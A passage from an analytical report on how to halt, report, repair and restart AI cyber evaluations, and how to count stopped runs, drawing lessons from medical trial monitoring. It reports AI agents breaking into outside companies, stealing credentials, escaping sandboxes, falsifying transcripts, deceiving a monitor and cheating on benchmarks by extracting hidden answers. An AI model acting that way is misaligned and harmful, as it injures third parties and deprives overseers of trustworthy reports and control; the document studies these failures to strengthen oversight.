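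The risk to each woman was small. The Writing Group estimated 8 extra breast cancers a year for every 10,000 women on the hormones, and 19 extra events in the combined index. At those rates, over the remaining 3.3 years, the women taking hormones would have had roughly 22 more breast cancers and 53 more index events than on placebo. Continuing would have made the estimates more precise, but the board already had enough evidence to conclude that the harms outweighed the benefits.

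The pills increased the rate of heart disease by about 29%, slightly more than the 26% increase in breast cancer, yet heart disease never crossed its limit. One likely reason is that the plan split a 5% allowance among seven outcomes besides breast cancer. That left about 0.7% for each, which was stricter than the limit for benefit. Evaluators who watch for twenty harms with equal care will run into the same problem. They should decide beforehand which one or two harms they fear most, and set the limits for those so that they take the least evidence to cross.

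Stopping the trial early left some questions open. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, a later review, notes that most participants started hormones long after menopause and that women who start earlier may face different risks. A longer trial would have collected more data on those women.

This method suits AI studies in which harm builds up, such as a persuasion experiment that distresses some participants or a red-teaming project that wears out its testers. It would be a poor way to decide whether to stop an agent inside a company's network. AI evaluators can also hide the model's score from the person watching for attacks on outsiders, who doesn't need to know whether the model is close to finding its flag. This would remove the temptation to let a promising run finish. Medical boards don't have this option, because the patients' health they monitor is itself the trial's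 result.

### What clean pilot runs can prove

Evaluators often try a test on a small scale first. A pilot without incidents is reassuring, but the true incident rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, where n is the number of independent runs. This estimate, called the rule of three, comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the incident rate p.

After 300 clean runs, evaluators can conclude only that the incident rate is probably below 1%. In a programme as large as the one Anthropic reviewed, a 1% rate would mean about 1,400 incidents. Evaluators would need about 30,000 clean runs to show that the rate is below the 1 in 10,000 that Irregular reports. They would also have to be sure that the monitor had missed nothing and that the model and set-up had not changed since those runs. A pilot can reveal common faults, but it does not justify leaving the main test unwatched.

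Serious problems can also be common. In AISI's July exercise, 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21%) included at least one out-of-scope action. If the runs had been independent, a rule to stop at the first such action would have had about a 50% chance of ending the exercise within three runs and a 90% chance within ten.

The runs were not independent, though, because some agents reused what an earlier one had left behind. The out-of-scope actions may therefore have clustered late in the exercise, which makes their timing less certain. The reuse also strengthens the case for stopping at the first such action. If what one agent leaves behind leads the next out of scope, ending the exercise early and cleaning up could prevent several later incidents.

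Under a rule this strict, AISI would have collected little data on Mythos 5, but it would have learned after perhaps a handful of runs that the set-up was unsafe for this model. Finishing all 43 runs with open internet access was a poor choice if AISI could have answered the same question with sealed ranges.

### Why optstop is not a harm rule

AISI's optstop tool, released in August 2026, already ends evaluations early once the scores are precise or stable enough. According to AISI, it can stop repeating a single task when its result is clear, or stop testing a whole group of tasks when the group's average is clear. A statistical model combines the results across tasks, so the tool can still estimate the average when some tasks have fewer attempts than others.

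Evaluators can introduce optstop gradually. They can first apply it to a finished evaluation to check that the shortened version gives the same answer. Next they can use "shadow mode", in which the evaluation runs in full while optstop reports when it would have stopped it. They let optstop stop evaluations only after both steps.

But optstop monitors only scores. If an agent attacked a hospital and then found its flag, optstop would record a success and keep sampling if the average was still uncertain. Its rules don't take harm into account, so it could stop in time to prevent harm only by coincidence.

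When successes are very rare, optstop requires more data. This is sensible for measuring ability, but it could even increase the danger, because nearly impossible tasks seem the most likely to lead an agent to act out of scope, and optstop would require extra attempts at them.

AISI's *Early Stopping*, the documentation for the same feature in its general testing software, describes similar uses, such as skipping further attempts at a task once the results are consistent. But this doesn't interrupt an agent that is already attacking someone, so evaluators need a separate rule for harm that can override optstop when it would continue testing to collect more data. They could still borrow shadow mode by running a new harm monitor alongside a sealed test for a week, without letting it block anything, to see how often it raises false alarms.

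### Who decides when everyone has a deadline?

At Irregular, a 24-hour pause would take up between a third and a half of the usual time for a job, while the client is waiting to release a model. This pressure can affect the decision even when everyone is honest, because an engineer who isn't sure whether an alert is serious will find it easier to believe that it's a false alarm.

The October practices leave the main decision with the organisation. The Vanguard USA reports that training runs, evaluations and deployments should start or resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. Senior leaders can take responsibility for a bad outcome, but they may also have the most to lose from a late release. The agencies also recommend working with independent auditors to assess the controls and monitoring, but that is different from giving auditors the power to stop a test.

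In medicine, the decision to stop is more independent of the researchers. In the Women's Health Initiative, the board made a recommendation about the combined pills. The programme also ran a trial of oestrogen alone, and *Impact of Cyclooxygenase Inhibitors in the Women's Health Initiative Hormone Trials* reports that the National Institutes of Health stopped that trial early because of an increased risk of stroke.

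*The Women's international study of long-duration oestrogen after menopause (WISDOM)* reports that the investigators in a British trial of similar hormones wanted to continue after the American result, and that the trial's steering and data monitoring committees supported them. The Medical Research Council, a public research funder, considered their case but closed the trial in October 2002. Key staff then found other jobs before they could code and analyse the data, and the main papers came out years late. Evaluators should set aside money and staff for closing a test properly.

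A workable rule for AI would let the evaluator, the developer or an independent monitor stop a test alone. Suppose that each has an 80% chance of recognising a harmful run, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them stops it is then 99%, compared with 51% if all three had to agree. The rule would also lead to more needless stops. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly stopping a harmless test, the chance that at least one does is about 14%. That seems acceptable for tests that could affect people outside the test, but it would be excessive for multiple-choice questions.

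The independent monitor matters most, because the other two may miss the same problem when they are working to the same deadline. A cyber evaluation may last only a few days, so a medical-style board that meets twice a year would be too slow, and the monitor could instead be a person on call throughout. The monitor's pay shouldn't depend on the test finishing, and somebody other than the head of the product launch should appoint them. A government evaluator such as AISI also needs an independent monitor, because it wants to finish its tests before a model's release.

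Contracts can reduce the pressure on everyone else. The developer can agree to pay for the hours lost to a stop and extend the deadline by the same amount. It should also agree not to treat an unfinished test as a pass. Otherwise, a developer could benefit from stopping a test just before it revealed a dangerous capability, and claim to have done so for safety.

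## What must happen before testing resumes?

Paying for lost hours makes it easier to stop a test, but someone still has to decide when to resume it. When OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July 2026, it had closed only the escape routes it knew about, and agents soon found another.

After a stop, evaluators need to notify the people affected, repair the damage, find the cause, search past runs for the same fault, revise the protocol, verify the revision and obtain approval to restart. They can start the first two steps immediately, before they know the cause. For example, a company can change its stolen passwords without knowing why an agent stole them.

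Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI have all resumed work they stopped after the incidents of 2026. Their published accounts suggest that each decided for itself that it was ready.

### The first notice

A useful first notice to a victim gives the time of the intrusion, the systems and accounts the agent reached, what it copied or changed, the network addresses its traffic came from, and the name of someone to phone. An explanation of why the agent did it can come later. Anthropic changed its explanation of its incidents between July and August, and victims did not need the final version to start investigating.

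According to National Law Review, the US agencies want evaluators to notify everyone whose system an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not its final target. Agents often use one victim to reach another. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, used accounts on four other services, so the owners of those accounts also had reason to check them.

Once evaluators knew about an incident, most of them went public within about a week.

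| Case | Learned of it | Told partners or victims | Told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Confirmed 24 July | Affected organisations, 27 July | 30 July |
| AISI's July exercise | 28 July | OpenAI, 3 August | 4 August |
| OpenAI's models in Irregular's environment | OpenAI heard from Irregular on 29 July | Affected parties, no date given | 4 August |

AISI contacted OpenAI six days after its security alert, which seems slow for a warning between partners. AISI had cut off access to its most capable models within about an hour, but other evaluators may have been running the same models with open internet access. A short confidential message on 28 July would have let the developers check.

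Most of the delay comes before anyone discovers the harm. The security executive writing in TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there. He adds that organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days. An Australian investigator would then have had about six days to save the earliest records. Google took four months to confirm one of its breaches, and with the same 90-day limit the earliest records would have been gone by then.

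Evaluators should send a provisional notice as soon as they have good reason to suspect a break-in, and ask the recipient to preserve its logs. A late warning can make it impossible to find out what an agent did, which is worse than having a company spend a few hours checking a false alarm.

An evaluator may have to notify many people. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, though some of them may not have suffered a break-in. An evaluator with two people answering the phone would struggle to help that many organisations at once.

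### Which notices does the law require?

The law requires few notices to victims. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. A break-in at one company would normally fall well below that threshold.

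SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents might meet part of that definition, because they falsified parts of their transcripts during a test of hacking skill. It is debatable whether this materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Even if an incident is reportable, the developer reports it to the state, and SB 53 doesn't require the developer to tell the company that the model attacked.

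The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily, sets more exact deadlines. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and two days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. But the Act largely excludes testing before a model goes on the market. Lawyers could dispute whether that exclusion still applies when a test of an unreleased model unintentionally reaches the internet. Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that EU regulators were in talks with both Anthropic and OpenAI in August.

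Computer-misuse laws punish unauthorised access but don't generally require anyone to report it. In the United States and Britain, the main offences depend on what a person intended or knew. They are hard to apply to an evaluator whose agent unexpectedly attacks a third party, but much easier to apply if the evaluator watches the attack and lets it continue. An evaluator who restarts a test with a known route to the internet still open would also find it harder to claim that a second attack was unexpected.

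Data-breach laws mostly place duties on the organisation that holds the personal data. Under EU and UK rules, it must tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk to individuals is high, it must tell them too. All 50 US states also have breach-notification laws. In a testing incident, the organisation with these duties is usually the victim, which may not know about the breach until the evaluator reports it. An evaluator that keeps copies of the stolen records may have duties too.

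These laws do not cover someone whose account an agent exploited without taking much personal data. The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA would cover that person, but the agencies describe all of them as voluntary.

The agencies also ask developers to share incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and an NSA centre after making any report the law requires. They want these voluntary reports to explain the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as the damage. But the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a centre that had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Developers who want others to learn from an incident should therefore also publish their own account.

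Lawyers may slow that down. National Law Review suggests that companies have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, so they can keep the findings confidential in a lawsuit. That is understandable, but the company should put the facts a victim needs in a separate notice that it never intends to keep confidential.

### Sharing a transcript without exposing the victim

A full transcript is far more useful to an affected company than a summary, because its staff can compare each command with their own logs. The US agencies recommend sharing transcripts and timelines with the victim's incident responders. Irregular wants a framework for sharing them in place before an incident. That seems wise, since two companies and their lawyers are unlikely to agree on one quickly during an emergency.

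An affected company should receive everything in the transcript about its own systems. Independent investigators need the whole transcript, under a duty of confidentiality. In the public version, evaluators can replace each name and address with a consistent label, such as "Company A", so that readers can still see when an agent takes a password from one company and uses it at another. They should remove the password even after the company has changed it, because people reuse passwords.

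Labels don't always hide the victim's identity. For example, publishing the name of Irregular's fictional company would identify the real domain it matched. An unusual error message or an exact time could also identify the victim. Before publishing, evaluators can ask someone who doesn't know who the victim is to try to work it out from the redacted version. They should also show the victim that version and delay publication until any weakness it reveals is fixed.

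Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that other researchers could build on its analysis. Publishing it was valuable because the dispute over the model's behaviour depends on details that a summary would leave out, such as how the model responded to each sign that the internet was real.

Keeping evidence can conflict with protecting the people whose data it contains. Once the victim has confirmed what the agent took, evaluators can usually delete the copied customer records and keep a log of which records they were. They should agree on this rule before a test begins. Otherwise, a routine deletion could destroy evidence, or an emergency order to save everything could leave strangers' data in storage for years.

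### Who repairs the damage?

The US agencies want evaluators to rebuild compromised environments, remove backdoors and hidden communication channels, and fix or report the weaknesses that the agent used. AISI's agents reused what an earlier agent had left on GitHub, so evaluators who restart without this cleanup may set off the same behaviour again.

An evaluator cannot make some repairs itself. TechRadar's columnist points out that the agencies ask organisations to revoke only the credentials "under the organization's control". The victim has to cancel its own access tokens, search for accounts the agent created, and check its code for changes.

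This is part of his broader criticism that the guidance serves laboratories better than victims. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and he argues that none of the outsiders harmed in 2026 was doing either when an agent reached them. He also objects that the definition of a control incident leaves out an agent that follows a hidden malicious instruction. The agencies exclude this case because they count the agent's actions as instructed, a distinction that hardly matters to a company whose database was stolen.

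The criticism is partly fair. The agencies do tell evaluators to notify victims and to accept reports from them, which are probably the two most important things an evaluator can do for an outsider. But his remedies mostly give potential victims more work, such as listing every agent they use and keeping logs for longer. A large company might manage that, but a volunteer who maintains an open-source project probably can't, and shouldn't have to prepare for someone else's experiment.

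Evaluators should pay for the investigation, the restoration of deleted records and any notices the victim has to send to its customers, because a company that never joined a test shouldn't have to pay for the consequences. Neither Anthropic's requirements for its partners nor the ten practices, as National Law Review summarises them, include paying these costs.

### Searching past runs for the same fault

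A newly discovered fault may have existed for months, so evaluators have to search old transcripts. One search may not be enough, as Anthropic found.

Anthropic's wider search, in which Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, found the four known incidents again. This is a useful check but not a very strong one, because a search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Claude also has an obvious weakness as a reviewer here, since another of Anthropic's monitors accepted Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated. Evaluators can test a search more thoroughly by adding several dozen invented incidents to the archive and counting how many it finds.

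A columnist in SC Media proposes that evaluators keep a dated record of every run. Each record would include the version of the test environment, its actual network access, the permitted targets, the model and its safeguards, whether other customers shared the environment, and where the evidence is stored. If an evaluator later found that one version had an open connection, it could use these records to list the affected runs in minutes.

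He also wants testing contracts to give clients two rights. An evaluator that finds a serious fault in an environment would have to notify every client whose tests used that environment, even if it found the fault during someone else's test. Each client could then ask the evaluator to check the client's past runs and report the result. Many existing contracts require notice only when something goes wrong in the client's own project.

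OpenAI heard about the faulty scenario only after Irregular had worked on the problem with another customer. The proposed clause would have given each affected customer a right to be warned about the fault. Small clients would benefit most, since they have less influence over an evaluator than OpenAI does.

The burden seems modest, because the evaluator doesn't have to reveal anything about its other clients. Deciding which faults are serious enough to report would be harder. Contracts could settle this by listing a few that must always be reported, such as unintended internet access or a fictional target with a real company's name. The clause would still protect only clients, so evaluators should use the same records to find and warn any outsiders their tests reached.

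### What Anthropic, AISI and Irregular changed

The most detailed new protocol is Anthropic's, published on 31 August. It applies to every organisation that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announces three changes that AISI made with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Irregular described its plans in August.

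| | Anthropic | AISI | Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | None by default | Tighter controls | New protocols for access |
| Checks beforehand | Verify isolation before each evaluation; confirm that tasks are solvable | Reassess the design of tests and environments | Recheck each scenario and its names before every run |
| Scope | State targets, actions and networks as instructions | Evaluators must justify internet access | Agree the set-up and assumptions with each client |
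| Monitoring | A live monitor ends the run and alerts a person | Real-time monitoring | More manual review and better log tools |
| Status | Internal and external cyber evaluations resumed by 31 August | Most evaluation activity able to resume by 1 October | Faulty scenario disabled |

By default, Anthropic allows no outside connection except to the model, and evaluators must keep the access keys for that connection outside the sandbox. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator must first determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. Irregular agrees that tests need better controls, but argues that a realistic test sometimes requires internet access.

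Anthropic also wants evaluators to phrase limits as instructions. If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, "You do not have internet access" becomes false, as it did in Anthropic's own incidents, but "You should not access the internet" is still a clear rule. Every evaluator should make this change, since it takes almost no effort.

One unusual new requirement is that evaluators ask the model to escape its sandbox. The model first looks for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration, then tries to break out under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This could itself cause an incident, so Anthropic wants evaluators to cut off internet access and, ideally, run the exercise inside a second sandbox. NIST, NSA and CISA likewise recommend using AI to test controls only where an out-of-scope action couldn't harm critical systems.

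AISI's main problem was its decision to allow internet access. On 7 July, three weeks before it discovered the harm, AISI published a case study about using advanced models to find misconfigurations in its own research platform. A search for technical mistakes is unlikely to reveal a problem with a deliberate choice, so AISI's work on how it makes decisions about risk may matter as much as its new monitoring. AISI calls the completed work a first phase, and the restart covers "most" of its evaluations, so some remain on hold.

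Irregular's engineers normally check that a fictional company has no real counterpart, but they missed an obscure domain. People also register new domains every day, so rechecking names before each run will help. A more reliable fix would be to use addresses ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing, so no one else can own one. If the model might recognize from the ending that it's in a simulation, and that would spoil the test, the evaluator can register a realistic name and keep it registered.

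In August, Irregular also promised a public white paper on running cyber evaluations safely, and OpenAI said it would contribute. OpenAI promised to review its own approach to outside testing within weeks, including how it handles requests for internet access and lowered safeguards, and when a test should stop. These are the right subjects, but unlike Anthropic's protocol, a promise to review them gives evaluators no instructions they can follow now.

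### What official guidance adds

The US agencies published their guidance in October, after Anthropic and AISI had restarted. It sets a higher standard of proof. According to National Law Review, the agencies say organisations should rebuild the model, its software and its settings from copies they have verified. They should check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls all work, and show that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Then they should document the decision to restart and the risk they are accepting.

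If the incident happened during training, developers also have to avoid penalizing the model in a way that could teach it to hide from the monitor. This can happen if the model loses reward whenever the monitor catches it. Anthropic therefore modified the monitor it uses in training, and it still had some high-risk training environments paused on 31 August. An ordinary evaluation doesn't change the model, so it creates this problem only if developers later train on the transcripts.

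*Securing AI testing environments*, the Australian guidance of 12 November, is largely for the senior leaders who authorise tests. Its key actions include working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, and using lessons from past incidents to improve later tests. AISI might have caught its mistake by doing the first of these, because it starts from what the agent is allowed to do.

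Little of this is compulsory:

| Step | Who asks for it | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Notify victims | US agencies | Voluntary, unless data-breach law or a contract applies |
| Report to government | California, the EU and the US agencies | Binding for some serious incidents, otherwise voluntary |
| Search past runs | US agencies, for similar agents | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it |
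| Isolate and monitor tests | Anthropic and all the official guidance | A condition of testing Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, otherwise mostly voluntary |
| Verify the fix and record the decision | US agencies | Voluntary |

Britain's testing institute, AISI, says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers, though its work could later inform formal standards. Voluntary guidance may still gain some force. National Law Review expects the American practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and to appear in contracts and insurers' questionnaires. A company that skipped the replay and then had the same incident again would find it hard to defend that decision in court.

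### How can evaluators tell that the fix works?

Replaying the incident is a good start. Anthropic's new live monitors passed this test. The filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would also have blocked all three main incidents, and a separate filter from its coding product would have blocked two. But Anthropic already knew what had gone wrong when it built the new monitors, so a replay can't show whether they would catch an agent that tries something else, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

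Waiting to see whether another incident occurs is a very weak test of a fix when incidents are rare. At the rate of break-ins in Anthropic's July review, there would be about a 65% chance of seeing no break-ins in 10,000 new runs even if nobody had fixed anything. Anthropic would need about 70,000 runs without a break-in to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen.

Evaluators can learn much more quickly by staging violations. For example, they can set up their own server outside the permitted network, have a scripted agent attack it, and see whether the monitor ends the run. If the monitor catches 59 out of 59 such attacks, they can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of attacks of that kind. They would have to vary the attacks, because a monitor that blocks forbidden addresses might miss a manipulative message sent through a permitted website.

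Testing can resume before every fault is fixed, but evaluators should be open about what remains unresolved. Anthropic's review of its internal evaluations found several sandbox faults that models had used, although none led to a break-in outside. Anthropic was still fixing these faults when it announced that internal cyber evaluations had resumed. It also hadn't finished studying why the models had misbehaved, and had publicly reported only three of the four incidents.

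Restarting at that point was defensible if the new containment would hold regardless of the model's motives. By then Anthropic had several layers of protection, whereas before it had relied mostly on one. But it would have been safer to fix the known sandbox faults first, or to explain why each was harmless.

### Who decided that it was safe?

Anthropic's account of its restart mentions no outside approval. Anthropic was planning an independent review by METR at the time, but that review concerns the past incidents and came too late to affect the decision to resume testing. AISI had help from the National Cyber Security Centre, which has deep expertise in network security. But the centre is also part of the British government, and supporting AISI is different from having the power to refuse a restart.

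OpenAI's decisions were internal too. Singh reports that it resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October, and announced this on 23 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. People outside the research team therefore have a say, but they all belong to OpenAI or its foundation.

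There is good evidence that outsiders find weaknesses that insiders miss. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher into OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes when they published their summary on 22 October. OpenAI could also redact the summary, so readers must take much of this on trust.

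In September, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, an internal OpenAI model briefly used a misconfiguration to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped work on its most capable models. The incident shows that OpenAI's first round of changes had left a gap, although the quick halt suggests that its response had improved. OpenAI has since barred live internet access from frontier training. It also has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape. AISI has run its simulated tests since July with the internet off, so they provide little evidence about its new internet controls.

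An independent approver could make future restarts more trustworthy without adding much delay. This person would need to see the full incident record, watch the planted attacks and have the power to block the restart. METR and Redwood's researchers had deep access to OpenAI's code and documents for three weeks, so companies can evidently give outsiders this kind of access when they want to. The approver could protect secrets by publishing only the decision, the conditions and the remaining risks.

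The approver could also allow testing to resume in stages. The evaluators would start with one model and a small batch of runs on sealed ranges. If the monitors caught every planted attack, the evaluators could add more models. They would restore internet access last, if at all. Each approval should expire when a more capable model arrives, because AISI's trouble began with a judgement about internet access that had been reasonable for older models.

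## What can the results still show after the protocol has changed?

When evaluators stop a test and restart it with the internet off, the new scores may be accurate, but they measure something slightly different from the old ones. Some of the old runs also never finished. Evaluators can still use the results if they keep the two versions separate and account for every stopped run.

### Comparing scores from before and after

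In an invented example, evaluators test two models on the same hacking task. Partway through, they cut off internet access for safety, which makes the task harder. Because of scheduling, most of Model A's runs take place before the change and most of Model B's after it.

| | Before the change | After the change | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 of 80 (50%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 44 of 100 (44%) |
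| Model B | 12 of 20 (60%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |

Model B did better both before and after the change, but it looks worse in the combined figures because most of its runs used the harder version. A developer that relied on the combined figures would put the stronger safeguards on the wrong model.

Evaluators should report results from the old and new protocols separately. To compare a new model with one they tested under the old protocol, they can retest the older model under the new protocol, but only if the developer has kept it available. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside evaluators need this kind of stable access to repeat earlier tests.

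A change does less damage when it affects every group at the same time. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, the new AI models arrived while both groups were working. The researchers could still compare the groups, but the result applies to a mixture of older and newer models.

Runs with set-up mistakes also need to be counted separately. A failure in one of AISI's July runs with the faulty prompt is very weak evidence about the model's skill, so it doesn't belong in the same total as failures with a correct prompt.

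### How to count the stopped runs

Suppose evaluators run a task 100 times. The model succeeds in 40 runs and fails in 40, and the evaluators stop the other 20 because the model acted out of scope. The success rate depends on whether and how they count those 20.

| Treatment of the stopped runs | Calculation | Success rate | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40 / 100 | 40% | How often the model finishes the task within the rules |
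| Drop them | 40 / 80 | 50% | How often it succeeds when nobody has to stop it |
| Count them as successes | 60 / 100 | 60% | The rate if every stopped run would have succeeded |

The choice makes no difference if the developer restricts any model that succeeds more than 10% of the time, but it may settle the decision if the threshold is 55%. Chance adds further uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval is about 30% to 50% for the lowest figure and 50% to 70% for the highest, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

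Dropping the stopped runs assumes they would have ended like the others, which may be wrong in either direction. Irregular found that its incidents usually happened late in a simulation, when an agent may be close to succeeding. If so, dropping those runs makes the model look weaker than it is. But AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks push agents out of scope. Those agents would mostly have failed, so dropping their runs makes the model look stronger than it is.

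Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients leave a trial. The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, their standard for reporting randomised trials, lists 30 items that a report should include, along with a diagram of how participants moved through the trial. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* warns that leaving patients out can bias the result if their reason for leaving is related to how they responded. The usual advice is to analyse everyone in the group they were assigned to, including those who didn't follow the treatment. When outcomes are missing, researchers can check whether the conclusion holds under different assumptions about them. The range from 40% to 60% comes from a simple check of this kind.

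The guidance also criticises a shortcut called "last observation carried forward", which uses a patient's last available measurement in place of a missing end-of-trial one. An evaluator would do the same by recording 20 steps for an agent stopped at step 20 of a 32-step range. That figure is a fair minimum for the run, but an average of such figures will be too low if some agents would have gone further.

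When evaluators stop a whole batch, they also end runs in which the agent did nothing wrong. Dropping those runs can bias the results, because the runs still in progress tend to be the long ones. Suppose evaluators start 50 runs together and stop them all after 10 hours. If the model usually needs 15 hours to succeed and gives up after 5 when it fails, nearly all the finished runs will be failures.

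### METR's three estimates for one model

The choice can matter much more in practice. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its attempt to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, that the model completes half the time. It is not how long the model can keep running.

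METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| How METR treated runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
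| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is roughly 24 times the lowest, compared with 1.5 times in the invented example. This is partly because a time horizon depends heavily on the longest tasks, and METR had no data for several of those once it left out the cheating. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people from a few minutes to an entire day. An estimate of 71 hours is therefore a projection far beyond the longest task in the test.

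Even the model's rank depends on the rule. Transformer reports that the 11.3-hour estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. An estimate of over 270 hours would presumably put it ahead of both.

METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That is a sensible approach when a measurement fails, but the conclusion depends partly on the developer's own evidence. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

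Cheating is a different problem from a safety stop. When a model cheats, the run finishes and the evaluators have to decide whether its result counts, but if they stop a run for safety, they don't know what the result would have been. Cheating inside a sandbox may harm nobody, and a model stopped for attacking a stranger's server might have been about to solve the task honestly. Sometimes an agent cheats and causes harm at once, for instance by breaking into a real company to steal the answer.

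If a model cheats by exploiting a bug, evaluators can fix the bug and repeat the task. If they stop a run for safety, they can resume it in a sealed copy of the environment, starting just before the forbidden action and with that action blocked. This would show whether the model could have succeeded another way, though it might behave differently if it noticed the change.

Counting either kind of run as a failure is reasonable when evaluators are measuring how much useful work a model can do, but it can be misleading when they are measuring how dangerous the model is. A model that finds a hole in the testing software has shown some skill at finding holes, and evaluators should describe that skill in the report even if the run scores zero.

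### A safer test can miss a real capability

Restoring the filters, removing tools or shortening the runs can lower a score without making the model less capable. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators are more likely to miss a dangerous capability when they have limited access, information and time. Query limits, for example, can leave them with too little data.

The testing time lost to a halt is easy to overlook after an incident. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and another outside evaluator, Apollo, each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a halt takes three days of that time and the deadline stays the same, the evaluators will have little time left to find faults and repeat runs.

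Whether to allow internet access is the hardest of these choices. Irregular warns that scenarios without it "lose fidelity". AISI now grants access only when evaluators justify the need, and is building finer network controls that it hopes will keep the tests realistic.

These positions differ in emphasis but are compatible, since Irregular claims only that access is sometimes necessary and AISI still permits it. AISI's rule seems the better starting point because the people put at risk by open access have no say in the test. The justification for access should explain why the particular question needs the live internet, since the need for realism could be cited for almost any cyber test.

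Irregular's faulty scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee reach sensitive data in a company's production database. That central task took place inside the simulation. If the model needed outside software, the evaluators might have been able to supply a local copy. A test of whether a model can find new information about an attack as it unfolds would be much harder to run offline.

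Evaluators can estimate how much removing internet access lowers a model's success rate by testing it on harmless tasks with and without access. They would need about 97 independent runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40%. With only 30 in each, they could easily find no significant difference and wrongly conclude that the safer test was just as good.

Open internet access can also make a model look more capable than it is, because the agent may find a published solution. A lower score after evaluators remove that access therefore doesn't always mean they under-elicited the model.

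### When researchers change the question

If the original test is too dangerous, evaluators may switch to a safer question. This is often the right decision, but if they change the question after seeing results, they can easily choose one with a convenient answer.

Medical researchers call one form of this "outcome switching". *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* defines it as adding, removing or changing a primary outcome (the main result a trial is meant to measure), or changing when or how researchers measure it. To detect switching, the reviewers compared each published report with the last version of the trial's public registration from before the trial began, where one was available.

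Outcome switching has been common in medical trials. *10. Changes to trial protocol*, from the EQUATOR Network, which promotes clear reporting of health research, cites a comparison of 102 trials with their protocols. In 62% of the trials, the published report had changed, introduced or omitted at least one primary outcome. Primary outcomes also differed from the protocol in 40% of 48 trials funded by a Canadian agency. None of the 150 reports mentioned the changes.

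An AI developer could do the same. Suppose it plans to judge a model by how often it takes over a whole network, but can choose from five measures, such as speed or the average number of steps, after seeing the results. If each measure has an independent 30% chance of falling below its danger threshold by luck, there is an 83% chance that at least one will. The developer could then report that measure to suggest the model is safe, without inventing any data.

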